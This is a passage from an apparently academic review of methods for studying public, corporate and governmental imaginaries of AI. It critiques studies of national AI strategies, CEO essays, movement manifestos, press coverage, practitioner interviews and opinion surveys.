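The third narrative contrasts hope with fear and then assigns people tasks. The Belgian strategy promises more time for family and creativity, and soon afterwards warns that the country is "at risk of falling behind". In the Slovak strategy, entrepreneurs must learn to use their data, and in the Cypriot strategy, teachers must learn new methods. Bucher and colleagues consider this narrative the most important because the contrast creates urgency and the tasks show readers how to respond.

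To check their reading, the researchers ran the documents through software that scores words as positive, negative or neutral, and used another word list to measure how arousing the language was. Most sentences were neutral or positive, but nearly every strategy had some negative ones. Most of the warnings in the Icelandic strategy came near the beginning, those in the Belgian and Austrian strategies were spread throughout, and the language of the German strategy became more emotional towards the end.

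This check is weaker than it looks because the software was designed for social media posts and will probably score a dry sentence about security threats as negative even if nobody would find it frightening. Language is another difficulty, since the team read most strategies in English versions, which governments may have written partly for foreign readers, and used online translation for those of Cyprus, France, Italy and Latvia. Two of the researchers checked each translation for unclear passages, which would catch nonsense but could easily miss a fluent mistranslation.

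Bucher and colleagues have some evidence of what the strategies' writers intended, from three interviews and from one team member's six months on three drafting committees, but they don't claim to know what readers felt. One adviser described the aim as creating "something like a political mandate for action" and wanted to calm media "hysteria" about AI. Another recalled a country where the president had imposed the rhetoric. These remarks are valuable because readers can rarely tell from a finished document who insisted on a sentence, but all the quoted remarks come from these two advisers.

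The researchers stressed what the strategies had in common and deliberately limited the comparison between countries. A deadline explains part of the similarity. In December 2018 the European Commission asked every member state to have a strategy by the middle of 2019, and a government that had to produce one quickly would naturally look at what its neighbours had written. Bucher and colleagues add that officials may choose safe, generic language to avoid blame. Either way, the phrases shared by the 21 governments are weak evidence that their societies share a vision.

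### Disagreement over the EU's AI Act

A strategy presents a government's agreed position, so a study of strategies alone will tend to find agreement. Public consultations are one place to look for disagreement. In 2023 Onur Bakiner published an analysis of 302 responses to the draft AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Tech Monitor reported 304 submissions in total, so he covered nearly all of them.

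According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Bakiner found several competing imaginaries. The respondents disagreed about what AI fundamentally is, how it relates to society, politics and law, whether law can or should guide the development of technology, and how far law should intervene in scientific and technical debates. Different groups described their concerns differently, and many also disagreed with the lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should affect the rules.

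These findings make it hard to speak of a single "European imaginary" of AI. Two respondents who both want safe and useful AI could still want quite different laws, because one thinks legislation can steer technology and the other thinks it can only hinder it. A researcher comparing the EU with China from official texts alone would miss this disagreement, and would be comparing the Chinese government's position with the outcome of a long argument within the EU.

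Consultation responses are also biased towards people with the time and money to write them. *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) reports that the technology industry spends more on lobbying in Brussels than any other. The responses are good evidence of which views exist, but not of how many Europeans hold each one. Many of the respondents' visions may also each belong to a single company or campaign group, and would count as imaginaries only with further evidence that they are shared and have stabilised.

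### Choosing passages and dates

Reading whole strategies is slow, but it matters because Bucher and colleagues found that values cluster in the definitions, fear and hope in the sections on threats and opportunities, and responsibilities in the lists of measures. Someone who read only the ministers' forewords would probably find much pride and urgency but very little about who has to do what. Researchers also need to read the whole document before claiming that a government left something out.

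Selected passages are enough for a narrower question. *Sociotechnical imaginaries of artificial intelligence in EU law making* covers the AI Act debates only where they concern crime and security. Before reading, the researcher in a study like this should set a rule for choosing passages, such as including every paragraph that mentions the police. Otherwise, the researcher can easily pick the most striking sentences and call them typical.

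Documents from the same date allow a cleaner comparison between countries, because all the writers knew about the same technology. Showing that a vision lasts requires documents from several dates, close enough together to catch changes in between. Someone who compared only the American documents of 2018 and 2025 would find a steady free-market vision and miss the 15 months in which official policy was different.

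Changes in the type of document can look like changes in the vision. Oleart and Flores Moleón compare the EU's ethics guidelines of 2019, the AI Act of 2024 and a code of practice for general-purpose AI from 2025. They ask the same eight questions of each, including what future it treats as desirable, which risks it names and who is responsible for dealing with them. They argue that the EU now relies on large technology companies to help make the rules as well as follow them. But the first document is expert advice, the second is binding law and the third is a voluntary code drawn up with industry, which would give companies a large role in any year. Oleart and Flores Moleón accept that the three are not equivalent. Comparing two codes, or two strategies by the same ministry, would give firmer evidence that the vision had changed.

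### Finding out whether anyone acted on a strategy

Bareis and Katzenbach treat a national AI strategy as a mixture of talk and policy because it contains visions and allocates money. They argue that the money might eventually lock a country into its chosen path. But announced funding may never be paid out, and their study contains no spending records. Bucher and colleagues collected other national plans linked to the strategies but used them only as background.

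Governments also have reasons to make statements that commit them to very little. Bareis gives the example of the 2018 United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where the German delegation proposed that a weapon must be able to "develop self-awareness" to count as autonomous. No existing weapon could do that, so a ban using this definition would have restricted nobody. Bareis attributes such definitions partly to confusion about AI and partly to national strategy. He now thinks "imaginary" is an inadequate word for futures like these and that researchers should pay more attention to hype.

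To separate talk from policy, a researcher can list every commitment in a strategy, with the responsible body, the sum and the deadline, and check each one against other records. Suppose the ministry in the tutor country promised AI tutors for 500 schools within three years, at a cost of 200 million euros. The budget would show whether parliament approved new money or the ministry relabelled an old fund for laptops. The year-end accounts would show how much the ministry spent. Tenders and contracts would show whether it bought anything, and staff lists would show whether anyone was working on the project. Answers to parliamentary questions and reports by the national audit office often explain why a programme stalled. If the money came out of the laptop fund and the ministry never issued a tender, the strategy was mostly talk.

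Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho (2023) made this kind of check in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*. They identified 45 separate requirements in one American law and two executive orders, including the 2019 order that Bareis and Katzenbach had analysed. From public information, they could confirm that the government had met fewer than 40 percent of these requirements, though the true figure could be higher because agencies may do some things without publishing them. Nearly half of the agencies they examined had not published the required list of their AI uses, even though some of those agencies were demonstrably using machine learning. Someone who had read only the 2019 order would not have known that so much of it might not have been carried out.

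Some commitments, such as a ministry's promise to "explore the potential" of AI tutors, are too vague to check, and a study should count them separately. A study should also allow time for action, since the adviser who spoke of a mandate expected it to come later. If a strategy has no budget after six months, the government may still fund it in the next budget, but after three years without money, staff or rules it is reasonable to conclude that nobody is acting on it. A government can also spend heavily on AI without publishing a strategy. Nine of the countries in Bucher and colleagues' region had no strategy when the team collected its documents, so a researcher could learn what they were doing about AI only from their budgets and laws.

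## Analysing company essays and movement manifestos

An essay by the head of a company or a manifesto from a campaign group usually commits nobody to spending anything, so a researcher can't check it against a budget, as they could a government strategy, and has to start with the wording. Two recent studies of such texts used methods simple enough for a reader to repeat.

### Why two essays

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays that the heads of rival AI companies published in the autumn of 2024. Sam Altman of OpenAI published "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website on 23 September, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October.

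The two essays Barkett chose can't represent an industry, but they are comparable. Both were written by chief executives for the general public, so Barkett isn't comparing, say, a letter to shareholders with testimony to Congress, and they appeared within weeks of each other. The two companies also compete and have different cultures and stated attitudes to risk, so each has a reason to sound different. If their leaders still argue in the same way, one man's personality probably isn't the whole explanation.

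Barkett used critical discourse analysis, which examines how the wording of a text supports somebody's authority and what the writer leaves out. He first read each essay separately, noting its argument, its treatment of risk and its account of history. He then looked for what the two essays share despite their large differences in style. By his count, Altman wrote about 1,000 words and Amodei about 10,000, with many more caveats.

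Barkett describes both essays as visions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. But Altman instead writes about "superintelligence", which he does not define, and Amodei dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". By this he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. A researcher should record such differences before concluding that two people share a vision.

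### The four rhetorical operations

Barkett found four "rhetorical operations", or recurring moves in the argument, in both essays. Losey's *Can AI Really Save the Future?* reprints nearly all of Altman's essay, and Amodei's is online in full, so anyone can compare Barkett's account with the originals.

*Self-exemption* means that a writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it on. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk as if they were "a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts that most cancer will be eliminated and the human lifespan will double.

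Careful writers often start with a disclaimer, but Barkett thinks Amodei's differs from an ordinary one because it neither narrows the claims that follow nor admits other possibilities. This is too harsh, because Amodei's confidence varies with the subject. He is bold about biology, but he writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and near the end he admits that he doesn't know whether his imagined world is realistic.

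The evidence from Altman is weaker. Barkett cites his remark that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", but this remark admits a risk without rejecting the role of prophet. A better example comes a little later in the essay, as reprinted by Losey, where Altman writes that the future is too bright for anyone to describe properly today. In the next paragraph, he predicts a space colony and "the discovery of all of physics".

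*Teleological naturalisation* means presenting AI's arrival as the next stage of a history that was already heading there. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and says the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Amodei writes of democracy and Enlightenment values that "this is where humanity was already headed", and that AI could get us there faster.

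Barkett emphasizes Altman's three-word summary of recent progress, "deep learning worked", which leaves out the people who chose and paid for the research. But Altman's next line is a longer version that ends "we dedicated increasing resources to it". Altman also warns that without enough infrastructure AI will become "mostly a tool for rich people", so he does think the outcome depends on what people do.

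The clearest evidence for this operation in Amodei's essay is a sentence that Barkett doesn't quote, where Amodei says the basic development of AI "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)". Amodei is less certain about the political results. He writes that a difficult strategy "could optimistically lead to" an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and that he sees "no strong reason" to believe AI will favour democracy by itself. Barkett treats the phrase "eternal 1991" as a promise that democracy will win permanently. A coder should therefore record that Amodei treats the arrival of powerful AI as close to certain but its political results as open.

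*Qualified acknowledgement* means admitting a problem and then immediately explaining why the optimistic picture still holds. Altman accepts that AI will change labour markets, but adds that he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

In Amodei's case, Barkett argues that the numbers make guesses look like calculations. That is a reasonable worry, but he misstates the range of Amodei's estimates as a speed-up of 10 to 1,000 times. Amodei's most extreme figure is 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, a speed-up of 100 to 200 times. Barkett also ends his quotation just before Amodei says he is "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year".

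Anyone repeating this part of the study could list every concession in an essay and note whether the writer answers it or leaves it open. Amodei leaves some open. He expects AI to eventually become so capable and cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He mentions a few possible replacements, such as a universal basic income, but says they all have many possible problems.

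*Implicit indispensability* means making the company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Barkett lists five ways of doing this:

- The word "we" shifts between humanity and the company.
- The writer offers the company's technology as the answer to enormous problems.
- The writer names no alternatives.
- The writer's closeness to the technology gives his predictions authority.
- Going without AI seems to mean leaving sick and poor people to suffer.

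The meaning of "we" shifts in Altman's essay. He means humanity when he writes that "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into computer chips, but the "we" in "we will solve the remaining problems" could be humanity, AI researchers or OpenAI. Amodei's last sentence uses the word in a similar way: "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real."

Barkett says neither writer mentions the commercial side of AI development. That isn't quite true of Amodei, who calls AI development "fundamentally driven by powerful market forces" and worries that companies praising AI sound like propagandists. But he says nothing about Anthropic's customers or investors, so Barkett's point holds in a weaker form.

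### Other explanations for the likeness

Barkett thinks the two essays are alike partly because both companies are building a technology with huge stakes and few established rules, and both need the public to accept their authority over it.

A simpler explanation may be that the two companies wrote similar essays because both want money and friendly governments. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler asked why Altman had published his essay when he did. The possible reasons he listed included the recent launch of a new model and a funding round of more than $6 billion, but he thought the most likely one was that the United Nations General Assembly was about to begin its annual debate. He read the essay as a request for governments to help with electricity and other infrastructure.

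Barkett replies that this explanation is right but incomplete, because it takes the companies' interests as given. In his view, an essay about the future of civilisation also helps to create a new role, the authorised guardian of humanity's technological future, and the company then acquires the interests that come with it. He adds that rivals would normally try to distinguish themselves from each other, yet these two essays share a structure that goes deeper than style.

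The second part of this reply is weak, because Barkett himself accepts that companies in a young field can all gain from telling the same story. What the first part describes may well happen, but showing it would take evidence from outside the two essays, such as officials who began to treat Altman as a guardian of the future after reading him.

The two cases are also less independent than they look. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and his essay came out after Altman's. Both men had watched AI systems improve as companies made them larger, and they may simply believe what they wrote. They may agree because the evidence is good or because they overlook the same things, and the wording of their essays can't show which.

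Analysing more texts would help separate these explanations. If the head of a drug company uses the same four operations in an essay on the future of medicine, the operations are probably common to chief executives' essays in general. If an academic with no stake in any company uses them to write about AGI, belief becomes a better explanation than money. Comparing what one executive writes during a funding round with what he writes a year later would test the market explanation more directly.

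Barkett has no such comparison. He limits his claim to companies that are at the technical frontier, stress safety, address policymakers and say that civilisation is at stake, and he adds that no other company fits this description exactly. He thinks this limit makes the claim easier to defend, but it leaves only the two companies he has already studied, so no other company could disprove it. His suggestion that others study Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI is more useful.

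Barkett acknowledges that he has no evidence of how readers responded, and he calls the essays attempts to project an imaginary. In the terms used earlier, they are vanguard visions until there is evidence that others have adopted them. Some early reactions to Altman were sceptical. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) noted that AI still made things up and cost a great deal to run. Losey, a lawyer who admires Altman, thought he paid only "lip service" to the problems, and Siegler found the promises vague. None of these three commentators accepted Altman's whole vision without question, though they can't be taken to represent the public.

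### Four dimensions, three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared movements instead of companies. They divided the AI debate into three groups by what each sees as the main risk. The existential risk group fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Accelerationists fear that regulation will hold back progress. Critical AI scholars focus on harms that are already happening, such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers.

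One text represents each group. The existential risk text is *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Oldenburg and Papyshev describe as the largest and most established organisation of its kind. Accelerationists have few formal organisations, so their text is the investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). The critical scholars' text is the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

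They then put the same questions to each text, under four dimensions:

- Normative vision of the future: What does the future society look like? Is AI a solution, a threat or something that enables progress?
- Social order and values: What part do different groups play, who wins and loses, and which values does the writer emphasise?
- Role of science and technology: Is AI the next step in a long history of progress, or a break with it?
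- Determinism versus agency: Is AI's course inevitable, or can people change it, for example through leadership, innovation or regulation?

Oldenburg and Papyshev's results, in short, were:

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Possible extinction; a good future only if people survive AI | Abundance through constant growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
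| Social order and values | Everyone loses if AI's goals conflict with ours; safety and survival | Entrepreneurs lead and regulators get in the way; ambition and free markets | Communities help to run research and receive pay for it; justice and care |
| Science and technology | Could speed up beyond human control | Can solve any material problem | Always political; sometimes better not to build it |
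| Determinism versus agency | Catastrophe unless countries act together | Prosperity if markets are free | Worse inequality unless communities resist |

The table shows where the three texts disagree, but it is weaker evidence about the three movements. Andreessen's text gives one man's views. MIRI wants countries to halt AI development or control it strictly, while other people who worry about extinction have chosen to build AI themselves. Amodei writes that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad the risks could be, so a coder would have to put him partly in the first column and partly in the second, even though he runs one of the most important companies in the field. Reading four or five texts from each group, including some by people who disagree with each other, would show which codes apply to the whole group.

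The three texts are also different kinds of document. MIRI was explaining a problem, so it focused on disaster, while DAIR was explaining how it does research and had less reason to describe a whole future society. Barkett's rule of comparing texts of the same kind would have helped here.

### Whether all three treat AI's course as fixed

Oldenburg and Papyshev's main conclusion is that all three groups present AI's future as "both inevitable and predetermined" unless people make the changes each group wants. But a prediction with that condition is not fatalistic, just as a doctor is not a fatalist for saying that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics.

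According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, MIRI wants a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligent AI. Nobody would campaign for one if they thought the future was fixed. Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic", but they also report that MIRI sees a narrow window in which governments could still act.

DAIR fits the conclusion even less well. It defends the right to refuse to build harmful systems, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves write that it doesn't imagine AI as inevitable. They call it determinist because it expects unequal institutions to keep producing unequal technology until people change them. But that is a prediction about what institutions tend to do, and it still leaves people plenty to decide.

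Andreessen comes closest, since he treats free markets and new technology as the only way to achieve prosperity. But he attacks regulators because he thinks they can obstruct both.

Oldenburg and Papyshev designed their study in a way that made this conclusion likely. They set out to investigate how the three groups present AI's future as inevitable, without first asking whether the groups do so. They also apply the label "determinism" so broadly that it fits nearly every text, and we learn very little about any of them from it. They find determinism in the EU's AI Act, because it assigns systems to risk classes in advance, and in the AI policies of Brazil, Russia and China.

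All three texts make the future depend on one kind of radical change: global control for MIRI, unregulated innovation for Andreessen, and grassroots political action for DAIR. Oldenburg and Papyshev call this "critical juncture logic". Like Barkett, they also argue that such visions push other futures out of view. That is a separate claim, and it needs evidence from outside the texts.

The fourth dimension would be better split into three questions: what the writer expects if nobody acts, who could change that, and how many different courses of action the writer takes seriously. MIRI's answers would be that catastrophe follows, that governments acting together could prevent it, and that very few courses of action are worth taking seriously. DAIR's would be that inequality worsens, that communities and researchers could change that, and that there are several options, since people could refuse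 a system, redesign it or change who controls it.

### Coding an essay from 2026

In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which is meant as a forum for Google, DeepMind and outside researchers, according to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026). One of its first essays was *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026), by Stephen Cave, a Cambridge academic and the academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

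A good exercise is for two coders to code the essay's summary separately before reading the rest. Because the summary is short, they can find the exact words they disagree about, then use the body of the essay to confirm or change their codes. The summary begins, "If AGI is to transform society, we must decide what transformations we want." It then proposes "a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope" informed by the turmoil of the twentieth century. The page's description adds that averting apocalypse "is not enough" and that AGI can help establish the conditions for human flourishing.

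When coding a text's vision of the future, one coder might choose "enabler of progress" because the text mentions flourishing, while the other might choose both that and "threat" because it also mentions the apocalypse. The coding question seems to ask for one answer, so the coders should agree beforehand that a text can have two.

Social order is harder to code because it depends on who "we" are. A coder who reads only the sentence would probably say everybody, while one who reads the whole website will see that the DeepMind Institute advertises "bold thinking on AGI from the lab that pioneered the field" and may decide that the company has the leading role. The coders need to decide beforehand whether the surrounding page counts. The summary names no winners or losers, so both should write "not stated" rather than guess.

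Cave's essay may not express Google DeepMind's vision, since Cave doesn't run the company and publishing an essay doesn't mean agreeing with it. The Institute's introductory essay would be a better choice for adding a third company to Barkett's comparison, because one of its three authors, Demis Hassabis, is the head of Google DeepMind.

On the science and technology dimension, the phrase "transform society" suggests a break with the past, while the lesson from the twentieth century suggests continuity. But the summary refers to that century's turmoil, not its inventions, so it doesn't show whether Cave sees AI as part of a long line of technical progress. A rule that only the history of technology counts for this dimension would resolve the conflict by excluding the lesson.

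The coders are likely to disagree most about determinism, because the word "if" can be read in two ways. One coder could take it to mean that AGI may or may not transform society. The other could take it to mean "given that AGI will transform society", in which case the change is certain and people can choose only its direction. Both would agree that Cave wants people to choose that direction. To decide between the two readings, they could look in the body of the text for a passage where he considers AGI never arriving, or a society that decides against it.

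Barkett's test for self-exemption is whether a writer's humility limits what the writer goes on to claim. A coder applying it therefore has to compare the phrase about a utopianism of humility with the proposals that follow before coding the phrase as self-exemption too.

One summary is far too little text for measuring how well two coders agree. Suppose instead that they label 40 sentences from several essays as "fixed" or "open" and give the same label to 30 of them. They agree 75 percent of the time, but if each uses both labels equally often, they would agree on about half the sentences by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the chance agreement from the actual agreement and dividing the result by the largest possible improvement over chance: (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean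 agreement no better than chance, so these coders should review the ten disputed sentences and rewrite their rules before coding anything else.

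## Finding out what the press, AI practitioners and the public imagine

Even if two coders agree perfectly about Altman's essay, they have learned only what future he wanted people to picture. To find out whether others picture the same future, researchers have to study newspaper coverage, talk to people who work on AI and question the public. They have done all three, though rarely in the same country or year.

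### Sorting newspaper articles by topic

Newspapers reach far more people than strategy papers, and their archives go back decades. In *AI anxiety?*, Wang, Downey and Yang compared how nine newspapers in the UK, China and India wrote about AI from 2011 to 2022. There was too much coverage to read closely, so they used topic modelling, in which a program finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same articles.

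The researcher decides how many topics to look for, say 20. In the most common version of the method, every topic is a list of words with a probability for each, and every article is a mixture of topics. The program starts with random guesses for the word probabilities and the mixtures, then keeps adjusting them until they fit the articles reasonably well.

Suppose 60 percent of an article on AI tutors comes from a topic with many words like "pupil" and "exam", and 40 percent from one with many words like "investor" and "profit". If "pupil" makes up 3 percent of the first topic and 0.1 percent of the second, the model predicts that it will make up 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.84 percent of the words in the article. This calculation doesn't use the meaning of "pupil". The program produces unnamed word lists, and the researcher reads the most common words and some typical articles before labelling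 one list "AI in schools".

The labels are therefore a matter of judgement. The number of topics is too, since asking for 30 instead of 20 may split one theme in two. Readers should check whether the findings hold when the number changes. English and Chinese articles share almost no words, so comparing them requires translation or matching topics by hand.

Wang and colleagues found both utopian and dystopian stories about AI, like those about earlier technologies. The debates mostly followed each country's existing priorities, hopes and fears. Some apparent imaginaries of AI may therefore be older national concerns applied to AI.

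Topic modelling is bad at distinguishing hope from fear, because a columnist who longs for AI tutors and one who dreads them use many of the same words, so both columns can end up in the same topic. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* therefore has the advantage of combining topic modelling with content analysis, which sorts material into categories. In the newspapers it covers, British and American coverage was more dystopian and focused on job losses and misinformation, while Chinese and Indian coverage was more utopian and emphasised technological leadership, growth and social progress.

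The choice of newspapers can change the result. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) reports an index of "AI anxiety", the extent to which headlines present AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. The index covers 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers around the time of ChatGPT's launch. Anxiety rose in the regional papers and fell in the national ones, so a study of national papers alone would have missed the regional rise.

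None of these methods shows what readers believe. Vicsek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disappointment or hype* that news media both reflect hype about technology and add to it. Newspaper coverage is good evidence that a vision is circulating but fairly poor evidence that the public has adopted it.

### Who promotes which vision

Word counts don't reveal who is behind a vision either. Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng (2025), in *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, tried to find out by interviewing 40 experts in the US, Germany and China for 30 to 60 minutes each. The experts came from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society. For each interview, the researchers noted who promoted a vision, what kind of AI it involved, who would find it desirable, and when and where it was set. They identified three main visions per country:

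| Country | Vision | Main promoters |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A race for digital sovereignty, run through good regulation | Government, industry associations, NGOs |
| Germany | A tool under human control | Academics, NGOs, industry |
| Germany | Cooperation across sectors and borders to stay competitive | Industry, allied advocacy groups, unions |
| US | A race for global dominance | Government, industry |
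| US | The key technology of the future, with companies regulating themselves | Industry |
| US | A tool for which people are responsible | Academics, NGOs, industry researchers, journalists |
| China | A trustworthy solution to most social problems | Several sectors |
| China | An AI superpower that is stumbling | No particular sector |
| China | A tech culture that chases quick returns | No particular sector |

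Only the race appears in all three countries, each time with a fear of being left behind. The last Chinese entry is hardly an imaginary in the 2015 sense, because the interviewees were complaining about how their industry works now. One said the industry needed "idealism".

The American interviews also show why a company's public vision may differ from its employees' views. One interviewee explained that the company said "AI" in public while the staff talked about specific functions of models. Others described the technology in more modest terms than their employers did.

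The forty interviews cover only three or four people from each sector in each country, and the researchers found some of them through earlier interviewees. They interviewed no NGOs or journalists in China. Few civil society groups there work on AI, and the journalists who gave background advice declined to be interviewed. The state owns most Chinese media organisations, so in the newspaper studies, optimism in a Chinese newspaper may repeat the government's vision and shouldn't count as independent evidence that other people share it.

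In her doctoral thesis, *Negotiating the future of AI*, Richter (2026) concludes that the "race" and "tool" visions change as they spread between countries, and that no single group entirely dominates the debate. This is plausible for the people she interviewed. But they all take part in that debate for a living, and many gave their views on what other sectors thought, which is weaker evidence than asking people in those sectors.

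### What practitioners pictured in 2018 and 2019

Hautala and Heino (2023), in *Spectrum of AI futures imaginaries by AI practitioners in Finland and Singapore*, interviewed 35 AI practitioners in person between autumn 2018 and summer 2019. Eighteen worked at companies and 17 at universities. They ranged from company founders to robotics students, and only six were women.

Hautala and Heino asked about the best, worst and likely futures. They placed each person's answers on a line from best to worst, then grouped the lines into three "continuums":

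| Best future | Worst future | Where the likely future falls |
|---|---|---|
| People live alongside AI and have time for a meaningful life | AI controls or destroys humanity | Towards the best |
| People and AI innovate together in a sustainable democracy | Inequality grows, and people fear their dependence on technology | In between |
| A sustainable economy in which power is widely spread | Corporations control AI and the data | Towards the worst |

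(The article's conclusion swaps the last two likely futures, but its introduction and results match the table.)

So the people who described the most terrible future were the most hopeful about the likely one. Hautala and Heino suggest that these people may expect a good future because they can imagine a dreadful alternative. A simpler explanation is that they were answering a question about the worst future, and "AI kills everyone" is the obvious answer whether or not you expect it.

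The pessimists had a more ordinary worry, that a few corporations already held most of the data. Many of them worked in small companies or universities and felt powerless to change this. One founder who disliked the market's concentration also said the best outcome for his own company would be that "Google or another buys us".

The practitioners generally expected AI as intelligent as humans to arrive eventually, but their guesses of when ranged from 15 to 300 years away. Writing after ChatGPT's release, Hautala and Heino concluded that even these practitioners had not imagined how fast AI would progress and spread. One reason they give is that the practitioners worked far from the leading companies and couldn't see how advanced some systems already were. Another is that the practitioners judged progress by comparing machines with people, which may be a poor way to understand a different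 kind of intelligence.

The conclusion about speed rests partly on what interviewees didn't mention. The interviews were about good, bad and likely futures, and someone who never mentioned a chatbot that writes essays may not have been asked about one. The first explanation would also need a comparison with people at the leading companies, whom Hautala and Heino didn't interview.

They define an imaginary as an individual's interpretation of desirable or undesirable futures, which suits interviews but drops the requirement that a group share the imaginary. Their three continuums show what some practitioners had in common, but not that practitioners as a profession share a vision or act on one.

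### A survey about sentient AI

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation in New York, surveys Americans about AI that might have feelings. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) analyses two waves of the survey, one with 1,232 respondents in November and December 2021 and the other with 1,169 in April and May 2023. The recruiters matched the sample to the US census on characteristics such as age, income and region.

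Respondents had to imagine a world in which sentient AI was already widespread, where "sentient" meant capable of experiences such as happiness and suffering. They then answered six questions about it on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The averages were:

- People use AIs as subjects in scientific and medical research: 3.43
- People exploit AIs for their labour: 3.25
- It is important to reduce the share of AIs that are unhappy: 3.05
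- The welfare of AIs is an important social issue: 2.94
- Advocacy for AI rights is necessary: 2.93
- People treat AIs cruelly: 2.79

Respondents who saw more of a mind in today's AI gave higher answers to all six questions, as did more liberal respondents. Answers to the three questions about treatment did not differ significantly by year, although ChatGPT came out between the two waves.

Pauketat and colleagues call these answers forecasts, but they have no date or probability, so nobody could score them. They are better read as descriptions of one hypothetical world. Respondents had to accept that world to answer, so the survey doesn't show whether they expect it. It also doesn't show whether they want it, since someone who gives "exploitation" a 5 may be appalled by it. An average near 3 can come from people who disagree strongly or from people who have never thought about the question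 and choose the middle.

### A weekend of deliberation in four countries

Most people have had little reason to think about how AI should behave, so a survey may record opinions they made up on the spot. A deliberative poll tries to fix this by measuring opinion before and after people learn about a subject and discuss it.

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe a community forum that Meta ran with Stanford University and the Behavioural Insights Team in October 2023. The 1,545 participants, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, received briefing materials with arguments for and against 38 proposals about chatbots, such as whether a chatbot should reveal that it is a bot and whether users should be allowed romantic relationships with one. Over a weekend they discussed the proposals in small video groups and questioned panels of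 experts. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same two surveys as the participants but didn't deliberate.

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

Participants became less critical in some ways, but agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the US. The share who had used ChatGPT or something similar also rose, by 7 to 12 points, so part of the change in opinion may come from trying the product.

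Chang and colleagues overstate their findings when they say the results apply to each country's general population. The polling company YouGov first interviewed over 16,000 people from its online panels, and fewer than one in ten took part. Weighting can correct for age, gender and education, but hardly for willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. The control group doesn't fully solve this problem, because 74 percent of its members completed the study, compared with 39 percent of those invited to deliberate.

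In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries of AI and Its Associated Factors*, Fan, Lee and Siu read the same poll as evidence of public imaginaries. They used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. In their account, participants wanted a future with user consent and privacy protection, without human rights violations or AI that replaces human contact.

These are sensible wishes, but the organisers chose the proposals, and Meta chose the countries. Participants could rank the futures on the agenda much more easily than they could propose another, such as a society with far fewer chatbots. The poll is therefore better evidence of how people judge certain designs after thinking about them than of what they would imagine unprompted.

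### Good or bad for humanity

The broadest evidence comes from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of people's beliefs. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories, where interviewing began in 2024 or 2025. Of those who chose either answer when asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 57.4 percent said good. But 4,730 people had not heard of AI and nearly 2,000 didn't know, so fewer than half of all respondents gave a favourable answer.

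Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model to predict the answer from people's other responses. Given one person who said "good" and one who said "bad", the model could tell which was which about 77 percent of the time. The best single predictor was whether a person thought science and technology make the world better.

They also sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their answers to the AI question. The share who answered that question favourably ranged from 49.1 percent among "religious social traditionalists" to 62.2 percent among "secular private-choice individualists". Yet group membership explained only 0.7 percent of the variation between individuals, and opinion within every group was deeply divided.

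Groups of countries with similar shares of "good" answers also differed in how strongly those answers were linked to faith in science. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, 65.7 percent of those with an opinion said "good", but faith in science had no clear link to the answer. In a group of more secular countries that included Canada, Japan and Sweden, 61 percent said "good" and the link was strong. Some of the contrast may come from differences in how countries seem to have recorded "not heard of it" in the interviews. Morocco and Singapore recorded no such answers.

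Flanders and Nungsari themselves say that one broad question cannot recover a complete imaginary. In the country with the AI tutors, a mother may say "good" because she pictures her son getting the attention that rich children get. An official may say "good" because he pictures closing half the village schools. A teacher who says "bad" may picture the same closures. Counting the answers would group the official with the mother, although he shares his picture of the future with the teacher.

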